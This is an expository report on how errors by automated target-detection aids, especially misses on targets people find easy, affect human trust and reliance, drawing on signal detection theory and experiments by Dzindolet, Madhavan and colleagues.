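# How errors on easy targets reduce trust in automated detection aids

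## Terms and measures used to study target-detection aids

A target-detection aid is a machine that indicates whether a target is present in an image, or where it is, while a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use such aids to look for tumours, and military imagery analysts use them to look for vehicles. A detector is an aid that finds objects in images by computer vision. Suppose an analyst is searching aerial photographs with a detector. In one photograph, it marks a vehicle half hidden under trees that she had overlooked. A few photographs later, it misses a tank in the middle of an open field.

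This report examines the claim that people lose more trust in a detection aid when it misses a target they see at once than when it misses one they would have missed too, and that they then rely on the aid less, even on images where its advice would have helped them.

Laboratory experiments have found that errors on easy targets lower trust in detection aids. Researchers use separate measures for how well an aid performs, how hard an image is for people, what people think of the aid, and what they do with its advice.

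### Hits, misses, sensitivity and criterion

An image either contains a target or does not, and the aid reports either "present" or "absent", so there are four possible outcomes. When there is a target, "present" is a hit and "absent" is a miss. When there is no target, "present" is a false alarm and "absent" is a correct rejection. The same terms describe a person working alone. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout*, for example, introduces them with a radiologist looking for a tumour in a CT scan. In the analyst's case, the half-hidden vehicle was a hit for the detector and the tank was a miss.

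The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of images that contain a target. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of images that contain no target. Reliability, the figure experimenters most often report for an aid, is the share of all images on which the aid is right.

Reliability combines sensitivity and the decision criterion, which signal detection theory separates. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the theory assumes an observer reduces each image to a single value. For a person, this might be how much the most suspicious patch looks like a vehicle; for a detector, it might be a confidence score. Images with targets yield higher values on average, but the two sets overlap because some bushes and vehicles look alike. The observer answers "present" whenever the value exceeds a threshold,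 called the decision criterion. A low criterion catches most targets but produces many false alarms, while a high one produces few false alarms but misses more targets. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets of values lie. Only a gain in sensitivity can raise the hit rate and cut the false-alarm rate at the same time.

The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two sets in units of their standard deviation. The usual measure of the criterion is *c*, its distance from the neutral point that favours neither answer. Both follow from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

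*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies. A proportion of one half gives 0, and larger proportions give positive numbers. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the hit rate is .9332 and the false-alarm rate is .3085, which give *z* values of 1.50 and −0.50. So *d′* is 1.50 + 0.50 = 2.00, and *c* is −(1.50 − 0.50)/2 = −0.50. A *d′* of 0 would mean that the observer could not tell targets from background. The negative *c* means that the observer leans towards answering "present".

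Now hold *d′* at 2.00 and move only the criterion. If half the images contain targets, reliability is 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)/2, a formula from teaching notes at the University of Birmingham, and the results are these:

| Criterion *c* | Targets hit | Targets missed | False-alarm rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| +0.50 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 81.2% |

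The aids in the top and bottom rows have the same sensitivity and reliability, but an analyst would see the top one miss about one in fifteen targets and the bottom one miss nearly a third. Reliability alone is therefore a poor guide to which errors a person has seen.

*d′* is independent of the criterion only if both sets of values follow bell curves of equal width, and researchers cannot confirm this from yes-or-no answers alone. It also has no finite value when an observer finds every target, as can happen when targets are easy, because a hit rate of 1 corresponds to an infinite *z*. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding a half to the counts of hits and false alarms and one to the number of images of each kind. An observer who finds all of 50 targets then has a hit rate of .990, and one who finds all of 200 has a hit rate of .998, so very high *d′* values on easy images are partly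 a product of the correction.

### Easy and hard cases

Difficulty here always means difficulty for people. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) follow standard practice in educational testing and define a task's difficulty as the share of people who get it wrong. To measure the difficulty of a photograph, researchers show it to a group of people who have no aid and count the wrong answers. A photograph is easy if 2 people in 100 overlook the tank in it, and hard if 70 in 100 overlook the half-hidden vehicle. An aid's mistake on an easy photograph is called an easy error, and its mistake on a hard one is called a hard error. Photographs without targets can also be easy, so an aid that answers "present" for a bare field that everyone calls empty has made an easy false alarm.

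Studies have no agreed boundary between easy and difficult items. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), which used short product descriptions instead of pictures, counted an item as easy only if every judge classified it correctly. Its "difficult" items were those that about 70 to 80% of judges got right, and its "impossible" items were those that about 40 to 60% got right, which is roughly what guessing between two answers would produce. Another study may call images "difficult" when most people get them wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) instead places distorted photographs on a continuous scale. It measures how far people's accuracy falls from its level on undistorted photographs, then divides that drop by the normal spread of scores on the undistorted ones.

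The share of wrong answers also depends on who is looking and for how long. A soldier in a treeline may be obvious to a trained analyst who has a minute to look but invisible to a student who sees the slide for under a second. People with a low criterion, meaning that they readily report a target, will score well on every image that contains one, even when they didn't see it. Experimenters need to include images without targets to tell whether a target was easy to see or viewers were inclined to report one.

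None of this measures what is hard for a machine. People struggle to spot a vehicle under trees because leaves hide its outline and the contrast is low. A detector's errors depend on its training images and the visual features it learned from them, so it could miss a tank in plain view if it was trained mostly on tanks photographed from another angle. Thin training data cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes images that are easy for people and well represented in the training set but still difficult for the model. Xu and colleagues report that people's errors overlap more with other people's than with those of any model in their study.

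Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines can also coincide. Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet (2022), in *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks*, found that the scores YOLO, a widely used detector, gave to a soldier in camouflage clothing agreed closely with human judgements of how well the camouflage worked. How well human difficulty predicts a machine's errors must be tested for each detector and each kind of scene. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term human projection for the habit of assuming, without checking, that what is difficult for people is also difficult for the machine.

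### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish between trusting a machine and using it, though in everyday speech the two are nearly the same. *Trust in automation*, a review of the field by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects a machine, or another person, to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the aid's advice.

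Experimenters usually measure trust by asking people to rate it. Some instead ask how many errors a person expects the aid to make in the next batch of images. This second measure fits a theory, described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), that trust is simply the reliability a person predicts for the aid. The two measures can give different results, since someone can expect few errors from an aid and still feel uneasy about it.

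Reliance has more measures, and they are not fully interchangeable. The simplest is agreement, the share of images on which the person's final answer matches the aid's. Agreement can overstate reliance, though, because two observers who never communicate will agree on most easy images. A better test has the person answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this kind of measure; its "switch rate" measures how readily people adopt the machine's answer after disagreeing with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a step-by-step procedure of this kind. Other researchers measure whether people hand a whole set of images to the aid, or whether they choose to have their earnings depend on the aid's answers instead of their own.

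Reliance on an aid can change while trust in it stays the same. Suppose an analyst believes that a detector is right on 85 photographs in 100 and that she is right on 80, so she lets it decide the doubtful ones. After a month of training, she believes she is right on 90. She now overrules the detector, although her opinion of it hasn't changed. Dzindolet and colleagues base their account of automation use on this comparison between trust in the aid and trust in oneself.

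People can also keep relying on an aid after their trust in it falls. After a detector misses an easy tank, an analyst may lower her trust rating from six to three on a seven-point scale but keep accepting its "absent" reports, because she has 400 photographs to clear before noon and no time to search them all herself. Lee and See list time, effort, workload and self-confidence among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed low trust in AI systems but relied on them heavily. A drop in ratings after an easy error is therefore not enough to show that people relied on the aid less, which requires evidence of what they did next.

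Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also define specificity as the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function instead of the whole system. An analyst with highly specific trust could stop trusting the detector's results for open fields but still trust its results for woodland.

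### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for the two errors in relying on automation. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

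Dzindolet and colleagues measure misuse of a target-detection aid as the probability that the person's final answer is wrong when the aid is wrong, and disuse as the probability that the final answer is wrong when the aid is right. If an aid errs only on hard cases, the misuse measure can make its users look more trusting of it than they are. For example, if the detector misses a vehicle under trees and the analyst also answers "absent", her answer counts towards misuse, though she would probably have missed the vehicle without the aid.

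Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers who set the criterion without considering how rare the target is. For example, if the aid in the top row of the table examines 10,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a vehicle, it detects 93 of the 100 but also raises about 3,050 false alarms, so only 3 of every 100 "present" reports are correct. An analyst who learns to ignore these reports is right that most are false, but she will also ignore the 93 correct ones.

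Researchers use two standards to decide what "should" means in these definitions. Under the first, each piece of advice is judged separately, so accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis apply this standard when they describe appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Under the second, a person is judged by their overall policy for using the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues reason that a rational person uses an aid whenever doing so brings more gains or fewer losses than ignoring it. Someone who follows a very good aid will then occasionally accept a wrong answer while still acting reasonably.

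The two standards can lead to different judgments about the analyst and her tank. If she stops consulting the detector altogether, and it was finding vehicles in woodland that she overlooks, her policy becomes disuse, even though her doubts about its reports on open fields are well founded. If she ignores only its "absent" reports on open fields, where she rarely misses anything herself, she will reject many correct answers but lose almost nothing.

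## Experiments with photographs of camouflaged soldiers

Whether people misuse or disuse a detection aid may depend on when they see its advice. Dzindolet and colleagues found evidence for this in experiments they ran around 2000, mostly with students at Cameron University in Lawton, Oklahoma, and partly in collaboration with the US Army Research Laboratory. The experiments also led to the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and judge them harshly when they are not.

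### The slides and the people who viewed them

Each student viewed about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half showed a single soldier in some degree of camouflage, and the rest showed only terrain. Some soldiers were easy to see and others were hard to find. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. The student then answered "present" or "absent", taking as long as they liked, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The experimenters told students that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious mistakes, so students had no reason to favour either answer.

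The experimenters gave the students a "contrast detector", which they described as a computer routine that rapidly scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. The display showed the word "present" with a red circle if the routine detected a likely soldier, and "absent" with a green circle otherwise. The detector was simulated, so the experimenters could set exactly how often it was right, but its mistakes may not resemble those of a real image detector.

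Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) tested nearly 275 Cameron University students in three experiments, and the three studies that followed in 2003 also used Cameron students. None of the slide experiments in these two papers, or in the 2001 report that set out the framework of automation use, is described as testing soldiers. The only military evidence in the 2001 report is a remark that some Gulf War soldiers told interviewers they had turned off their automated systems. Dzindolet and colleagues called for tests in more combat-like settings.

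Soldiers might well have behaved differently. *Leading the Convoy*, an experiment on choosing a convoy's route, compared 29 members of special operations forces with 126 students and found that the two groups saw the situation differently and made different decisions. Trained observers would also find more of the camouflaged soldiers easy to see, so more of the same detector's misses would be easy errors for them.

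### What people expect of a machine

In one experiment, the experimenters told half the students that they would see the contrast detector's decisions and the other half that they would see the previous participant's. They told both groups that their helper was not perfect and asked them to predict how many errors it would make in the next 200 trials. On average, students predicted 14.19 errors for the machine and 46.17 for the human helper. They therefore expected the machine to be right about 93% of the time and a fellow participant about 77%, on a task where guessing would give 50%.

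Dzindolet and colleagues call this a bias toward automation, though they acknowledge that earlier research had found the opposite, with people expecting little of automated systems. In their 2002 paper, students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but in their decisions they were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines do not make mistakes. On this account, an error reduces trust in a machine more than in a human helper, because people expect humans to err. The schema would explain the results, but the experiments did not observe it directly.

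The students' predictions fit this explanation only loosely. They predicted 14 errors in 200 trials, or about one in every fourteen slides, so a student who expected that rate would have no reason to think less of the detector after its first mistake. Perhaps the students held the detector to a stricter standard than the number they wrote down. Or perhaps they expected it to fail only on certain slides, such as those where the soldier was almost invisible, and were surprised when it missed a soldier standing in the open. They were asked how many errors to expect but not on which slides, so their answers are not enough to decide between these possibilities.

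Later evidence has been less kind to the schema. Between November 2020 and April 2021, researchers ran three preregistered online experiments in which people received advice from an AI system, a conventional decision-support program or an experienced colleague. In the first, participants decided on loan applications. In the second, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was suspiciously bright, and in the third they estimated how much reactive material a chemical container held. All of them read that their helper was more than 90% reliable, and all worked through ten cases. For half of them, the advice on the seventh case was obviously wrong: in the X-ray task, for example, the helper reported 8% suspicious tissue in an image where the true figure was 59%. Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, with these average results:

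| Task | Experienced colleague | Decision-support program | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 84.7 | 78.3 | 76.4 |
| Simulated X-rays | 82.6 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Chemical containers | 78.8 | 67.1 | 66.8 |

Participants trusted the colleague most in every task. The obvious error lowered trust in the two tasks with images, but the drop was no larger for the machines than for the colleague. Participants also did not seem to regard their helpers as nearly perfect. In the X-ray task, they estimated the helper's reliability at 77% on average, although it had been right on nine or ten of the ten cases they had just seen.

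These results do not directly contradict the predictions at Fort Sill. The students there compared a machine with another participant as new to the task as they were, while the online participants compared it with an expert. The online participants also gave their ratings after using the advice, so the ratings are weak evidence of what people expect beforehand. The researchers excluded 77 people who had copied the obviously wrong advice exactly, because they could not tell inattention from excessive trust. This removed some of the most trusting people only from the groups that saw an error, which may have made the fall in trust look larger than it was.

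The online experiments cast doubt on the second half of the schema, that people forgive a machine less readily than a person. Another experiment found the reverse. After a human teammate and a robotic one had made the same obvious error, people were less likely to agree with the human's next recommendation than with the robot's.

The claim about easy errors can be true even if the schema is wrong, because it compares two mistakes by the same machine. People might lose more trust over the easy mistake even if they would react the same way to a colleague who made the same mistakes.

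### Advice before the answer

In one of the slide experiments, 91 students saw the detector's advice before they gave their own answer. Depending on the group, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the students knew its reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students answered wrongly with a probability of .27 when the detector was wrong (misuse) and .13 when it was right (disuse). Misuse was more likely than disuse at all three levels of reliability.

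They favour an explanation that the psychologists Mosier and Skitka call automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output as a shortcut in place of careful looking and thinking. In its extreme form, a person adopts the machine's answer outright, while in a milder form they still make a judgement but give the answer too much weight. The 2001 report illustrates the milder form with a study of airline route planning by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

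The slide task seems well suited to producing this bias. The slide disappears after three quarters of a second, so a student who is unsure what she saw cannot look again, but she can still see the detector's answer. Following it is also often sensible if she would otherwise be guessing.

Misuse and disuse are both conditional probabilities, so the larger one does not necessarily cause more mistakes. Over 200 trials, a detector that is right 90% of the time gives its user 20 chances to follow bad advice and 180 chances to reject good advice. The table below applies the average figures of .27 and .13 to each of the three detectors. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the averages hold equally in every group and treats them as plain proportions, whereas the original analysis used signal detection methods.

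| Detector's reliability | Student wrong, detector wrong | Student wrong, detector right | Student's total errors | Detector's errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 | 80 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 20 |

With the least reliable detector, misuse accounts for more of the students' errors than disuse. With the most reliable one, errors made despite correct advice outnumber the others by more than four to one, and a student would have done better by simply copying the detector. Students with a good detector therefore lost more by rejecting its correct advice than by trusting it too much, even though the rate of misuse in this experiment was higher than the rate of disuse.

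Newer research on such aids has reached similar conclusions. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and found that people used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. It started from the premise that people typically perform below the best level such aids make possible because they tend to underuse them.

If the simulated detector erred mostly on hard slides, the gap between .27 and .13 reflects both the difficulty of those slides and the influence of its advice.

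### Advice after the answer

In other experiments, students gave their answer and confidence rating before they saw the detector's decision, so its advice could not influence their answers. Dzindolet and colleagues appear to have published these experiments in full in 2002, so the two accounts should not count as separate evidence.

After 200 slides, some of the students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be rewarded for her own decisions or the detector's, and explained the choice in writing. She would receive 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials.

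Most students chose to have their earnings depend on their own answers rather than the detector's, including 81% of those who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, in which 67% of students chose to ignore an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

This is disuse by the rational standard, since the students gave up money they could expect to earn, though not much. Suppose a student was right on 80% of the slides and the detector on 90%. Over ten trials, she would earn an average of $4.00 from her own answers and $4.50 from the detector's. The satisfaction of being paid for her own work would cost her, on average, one 50-cent coupon.

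The students' written reasons suggest that some saw it this way. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others thought it was only right to rely on their own work, and one wrote that this seemed more "fair". Nine students with an automated aid (about 17%) gave moral reasons like these, compared with 24 (about 44%) of those whose helper was another person. Taking credit for a stranger's answers apparently bothered students more than taking credit for a machine's.

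Some of the self-reliance was not disuse. Among students who had learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% justified their choice by saying, correctly, that they would earn no more by relying on the aid. But this doesn't explain why they preferred their own answers when both options were worth the same. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control, even when the reward depends on ten randomly chosen trials that are already over.

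Pride may also make people reluctant to use a detector. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) proposed that the more people have invested in doing a task without a machine, the less willing they become to use one. They call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A student who has just strained to find soldiers in 200 photographs has made this kind of investment. She could have any of these motives without having seen the detector make a mistake, let alone a mistake on an easy target.

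The two arrangements contrast sharply, but they differ in more than timing. In the first, the researchers counted wrong answers on each slide. In the second, each student chose only once, after all the slides, whose answers would earn her reward. A student could rely heavily on advice when unsure about a particular photograph and still refuse to hand over the whole task. Dzindolet and colleagues describe the comparison as indirect evidence for automation bias, which is fair because the studies were separate and used different measures.

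Both kinds of decision matter to an imagery analyst. She is in the first group's position if her software draws a box around a suspected vehicle before she has looked at the photograph, and in the second group's if her unit asks her, after a month's trial, whether to let the software clear empty photographs by itself. She could trust the same detector too much in one decision and too little in the other.

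### Perceived utility

To explain both results, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people compare the aid's reliability with their own, and they called the outcome of this comparison the aid's perceived utility. People misuse an aid when they overestimate its advantage over them and disuse it when they underestimate that advantage.

When people compare the aid with themselves, a bias toward automation leads them to overrate the aid, at least before they have used it, and self-serving biases lead them to overrate themselves. Psychologists have found self-serving biases in many settings. For example, people exaggerate their part in a group's work and expect to finish more tasks in a given time than they do.

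Suppose a student expects the detector to be right on 186 of 200 slides, close to the average prediction in the experiment, and expects to be right on 170 herself. She sees an advantage of 16 slides and is inclined to use the detector. By the end, the detector has been right on 170 slides, and she judges this correctly. She has been right on only 150 but still believes that it was 170. The detector's real advantage is 20 slides, more than she expected at the start, but she sees none and disuses it because she overestimates her own accuracy.

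This makes feedback an obvious remedy. In a follow-up from 2000, summarised in the 2001 report, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce told students about the detector's superior performance after each slide, at the end of the 200 slides, or both. The feedback reduced disuse but did not eliminate it. The 81% who kept to their own answers had also received feedback, and Dzindolet and colleagues describe disuse in this procedure as widespread and difficult to improve. If perceived utility were the whole explanation, feedback should have eliminated disuse.

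The idea helps explain why making an aid more reliable sometimes increases its use and sometimes has no effect. If people compare the aid with themselves, an improvement should matter only when it raises the aid above their estimate of their own ability. Someone who thinks she is right in 80% of cases would still not rely on an aid that improves from 60% to 75%. This view was based partly on Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated juice plant, in which people's use of automation followed their estimates of its ability relative to their own.

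Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people supervise an automated monitoring system while they carried out two other flight tasks by hand. The system was consistently right 87.5% of the time for some people and 56.25% of the time for others. Both groups relied on it too much, while people whose system alternated between the two levels relied on it appropriately. The comparison with oneself can't easily explain the behaviour of the 56.25% group, because a machine that is right little more than half the time should not look better than one's own eyes. People seem to have noticed changes in reliability more readily than a constant low level.

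Workload also mattered there, as participants did not over-rely on automation when the automated task was their only one. Dzindolet and colleagues' framework includes workload, fatigue and boredom as burdens of doing the work oneself. The students at Fort Sill only had to look at slides, so relying on themselves took little effort.

The framework is less clear about how stakes affect reliance on the detector. It predicts that larger rewards and penalties make people work harder and rely more on themselves, which in combat could make disuse the greater danger. Dzindolet and colleagues also predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in the coupon experiments. Both predictions can be true, because choosing the detector's answers in those experiments took no more effort than choosing one's own, so a larger reward would only have made the better choice more attractive. However, the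 experiments did not vary the rewards, so they do not show how people would choose when missing a soldier has worse consequences than losing a coupon.

### Seeing errors and explaining them

The work from 2001 and 2002 did not address what happens to trust during use. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) examined this in three further studies with the Fort Sill slides. At first, students considered the detector trustworthy and reliable, in line with the earlier predictions. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

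The one exception was students who were told why the detector might err. They trusted it more and relied on it more. Such an explanation might be that the detector looks for contrast and that a patch of shade can produce the same contrast as a soldier. A person who knows this can regard a mistake as a known limitation rather than a sign that the detector is broken.

Dzindolet and colleagues report that the explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. This is understandable because someone who knows why a machine makes mistakes may still not know how often it makes them. The remark about shade would be equally true of a detector that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. A student would be correct to recover her trust in the more accurate detector, but the same remark would persuade her to misuse the other one.

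An explanation could be more useful if it helped people tell which advice to doubt. A student who knows that shade misleads the detector can be wary of "present" reports on slides with deep shadows and accept the rest. The rise in trust and reliance does not show that students used the explanation this way. If they had, they would have accepted more of the correct advice without accepting more of the wrong advice, but overall reliance includes accepting both.

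Briefly explaining a detector's weaknesses when introducing it to users can keep them from abandoning a good aid after a few bad mistakes. It will also keep them relying on a poor aid, unless the explanation includes figures for how often the aid is wrong.

### Which errors did the students see?

The experiments in the 2001 report varied how reliable the detector was, whether the advice came from a machine or a person, when it appeared and what feedback students received. The slides also varied in difficulty, and a student who plainly saw a soldier could then see the detector report "absent". But the experiments did not compare a detector that failed on easy slides with one that failed on hard slides, so they do not prove that errors on easy slides destroy trust.

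The 2001 report attributes disuse to people's inflated view of their own ability, their wish for control and their sense that they ought to rely on themselves. It does not offer obvious errors as an explanation. The published summary of the 2003 studies links distrust to seeing errors, without distinguishing errors on easy targets from errors on hard ones.

Students may still have noticed the detector's errors mainly on easy slides. In the experiments that gave the score only at the end, nobody told students during the slides whether the detector was right. A student who had seen no soldier could not know when the detector was wrong to report "absent". She could be confident it was wrong only when she was confident of her own answer, which would mostly have been on slides she found easy. Her distrust might have come from how obvious those errors were or from how many she noticed. To separate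 these explanations, an experiment needs detectors that make the same number of errors and differ only in whether the errors fall on easy or hard images.

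## Experiments comparing easy misses with difficult ones

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two studies close to this design in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Humans Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*. Participants searched for targets using an automated aid, and some trials were easy for people and others difficult. The claim that errors on easy targets are especially damaging to trust rests mainly on these studies.

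### Easy errors and disagreement on difficult trials

In the first study, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for one group and only on difficult trials for the other. In the second study, the aid erred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

In both studies, people whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less than people whose aid made errors only on difficult ones, and they disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. Their decision criterion also shifted downward, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

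In the first study, users of the aid that missed easy targets disagreed with it more on difficult trials than users of the other aid did with theirs, even though it had no misses on those trials. They also did worse overall. They could have been nearly perfect by finding the easy targets themselves and following the aid whenever a target was hard to find. Users of the other aid could not do this, because their aid failed on the same trials as they did. In Lee and See's terms, the first group's trust had low specificity, because a known fault in one part of the aid's work lowered their trust in all of it.

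Agreement rates alone would be weak evidence for this, because the two aids gave different advice on difficult trials. Suppose people find only 3 in 10 of the difficult targets and ignore the aid. They would agree with an aid that detects every difficult target on 30% of the trials that contain one. If the aid missed a fifth of those targets, they would agree with it on 38%, because they would also miss most of the targets that the aid missed. The second aid would therefore seem more influential, even though people ignored both. But people who ignored both aids would perform equally well with either and have no reason to rate one as less trustworthy. The differences in trust and performance therefore suggest that the easy errors changed how people used the aid.

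### The shift in decision criterion

When an aid misses easy targets, people have reason to doubt its "absent" reports, so they lower their criterion and become more willing to report a target after an "absent" report. In the first study, this could only hurt performance on the difficult trials, because the aid missed no targets there and overruling an "absent" report always produced a false alarm.

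The shift is harder to explain for an aid that raises false alarms. Someone who doubts its "present" reports ought to demand more evidence before answering "present", which would raise the criterion. Yet Madhavan and colleagues describe the effects of misses and false alarms as similar. The effects may be more alike in the loss of trust and the extra disagreement than in the direction of the shift.

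A model that Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 gives a standard for how far the criterion should move. In their contingent criterion model, which Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call the usual account of how people use yes-or-no advice, the aid reports first. The person then sets a criterion that depends on the report, low after "present" and high after "absent". If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the best setting is

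β = [1 − *p*(target | report)] / *p*(target | report)

Here *p*(target | report) is the probability that a target is present, given the aid's report. β is how many times likelier the evidence should be with a target than without one before a person decides that a target is present. The more reliable the aid, the more its report should shift this criterion.

For example, an analyst might be right on 65% of hard images without help, while her detector is right on 85%. Half the images contain targets, each observer makes misses and false alarms equally often, and their errors are independent. When the detector reports "absent", the chance of a target is 15%, so β is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. This is a criterion of 2.25 on the *c* scale, where 0 favours neither answer. The table shows how her accuracy on images reported "absent" falls as she lowers her criterion.

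| Criterion after an "absent" report | Analyst's accuracy on these images |
|---|---|
| 2.25 (best setting) | 85.1% |
| 1.00 | 82.0% |
| 0.50 | 75.8% |
| 0 (report ignored) | 65.0% |

At the best setting of her criterion, the observer overrules fewer than 1 in 100 "absent" reports and does barely better than if she copied the detector, because her own inspection adds little on these images. If she sees the detector miss a tank in an open field and lowers her criterion to 0.50, she loses more than nine percentage points on images where that miss was no evidence of the detector's accuracy.

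Earlier experiments found that people move their criterion in the right direction after an aid's report, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley warn against taking such shifts as proof that people adjust a criterion, because any strategy that makes a person tend to agree with the aid will produce the same pattern. The downward shift in Madhavan and colleagues' studies could mean that people required less evidence after every "absent" report, or that they ignored the aid on some trials and followed it on the rest.

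### Whether the aids made equally many errors

The second study compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that erred on both difficult and easy trials. If the latter made more errors overall, it deserved less trust regardless of which trials it got wrong. The published summary does not give the error counts.

One way to compare easy misses with difficult ones is to give two groups aids that differ only on easy trials. Suppose that over 200 trials, one aid makes 30 errors, all on difficult trials, and the other makes the same 30 errors plus 30 more on easy trials. Both groups would receive identical advice on the difficult trials, so any difference in how often they agreed with it would have to come from what they had seen on the easy trials. But the first aid would be 85% reliable and the second only 70%, so people might simply be responding to the larger number of errors.

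Alternatively, the experimenters could keep the total at 30 errors and move 15 of them to easy trials. Both aids would be 85% reliable, but the one with easy errors would give better advice on difficult trials. If its users disagreed with it more often on those trials than the other aid's users did, they would more clearly be making a mistake, though the agreement rates would no longer be strictly comparable.

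Adding a third aid to the first arrangement would separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their easiness. This aid would make 60 errors, as many as the less reliable aid, but all on difficult trials. If people trusted it as little as the aid with 30 easy errors, the number of errors would explain the result. If they trusted it more, the easiness of the errors would matter too.

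The first study avoids part of this difficulty because each aid made only one kind of error. If the two aids missed the same number of targets, they were equally reliable, and the easy-miss aid was more useful to a person who used it well. Even then, people may have noticed more of the easy misses than the difficult ones.

The finding also needs support from other tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) similarly examines how generative AI's errors affect people's reliance on it across tasks of differing difficulty.

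### The cost of ignoring an aid on hard images

An analyst who stops trusting a detector after easy misses pays for it on the hard images. Suppose she is right on 99% of easy images and 65% of hard ones, while the detector is right on 90% of easy images and 85% of hard ones. In a batch of 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard, her choices lead to these results:

| Policy | Errors on easy images | Errors on hard images | Overall accuracy |
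|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the detector everywhere | 5 | 175 | 82.0% |
| Follow the detector everywhere | 50 | 75 | 87.5% |
| Own judgement on easy images, detector on hard ones | 5 | 75 | 92.0% |

She makes 45 fewer errors if she uses her own judgement on easy images than if she follows the detector on every image. Ignoring the detector on hard images as well adds 100 errors. She would therefore do better to follow it on every image, including the easy ones it gets wrong, than to ignore it completely.

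Her experience will suggest the opposite, because she will notice nearly all of the detector's 50 errors on easy images. On the hard images, it corrects far more of her mistakes than it causes, but without feedback she can't tell when it was right and she was wrong.

The best policy in the table assumes that she knows which images are hard. She will hesitate over a blurred shape at the edge of a wood, but if she completely overlooks a vehicle, the image will look to her like an easy one of an empty field. Suppose she mistakes one in five hard images for easy ones and is wrong about all of them. If the detector is still right on 85% of the rest, her accuracy on hard images drops to 68% and her overall accuracy to 83.5%, barely better than ignoring the detector. She would recover much of the loss by still using her own judgement on images that seem easy, but looking again whenever the detector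 reports a target she hasn't seen.

Madhavan and colleagues recommended giving people specific information about the automation's limits, so that they can tell where it is more accurate than they are and where it is less. In this example, the useful information is the separate figures for easy and hard images. The analyst would learn from the detector's overall reliability of 87.5% that it is more accurate than she is on average, but not that she should overrule it on open fields.

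### How far people fall short of the best use of an aid

People use aids inefficiently even when the aids make no obvious errors. Bartlett and McCarley measured this inefficiency by comparing people's performance with seven statistical models of how two observers might combine their judgements. Each model predicts the sensitivity of the person and the aid working together from the sensitivity of each alone.

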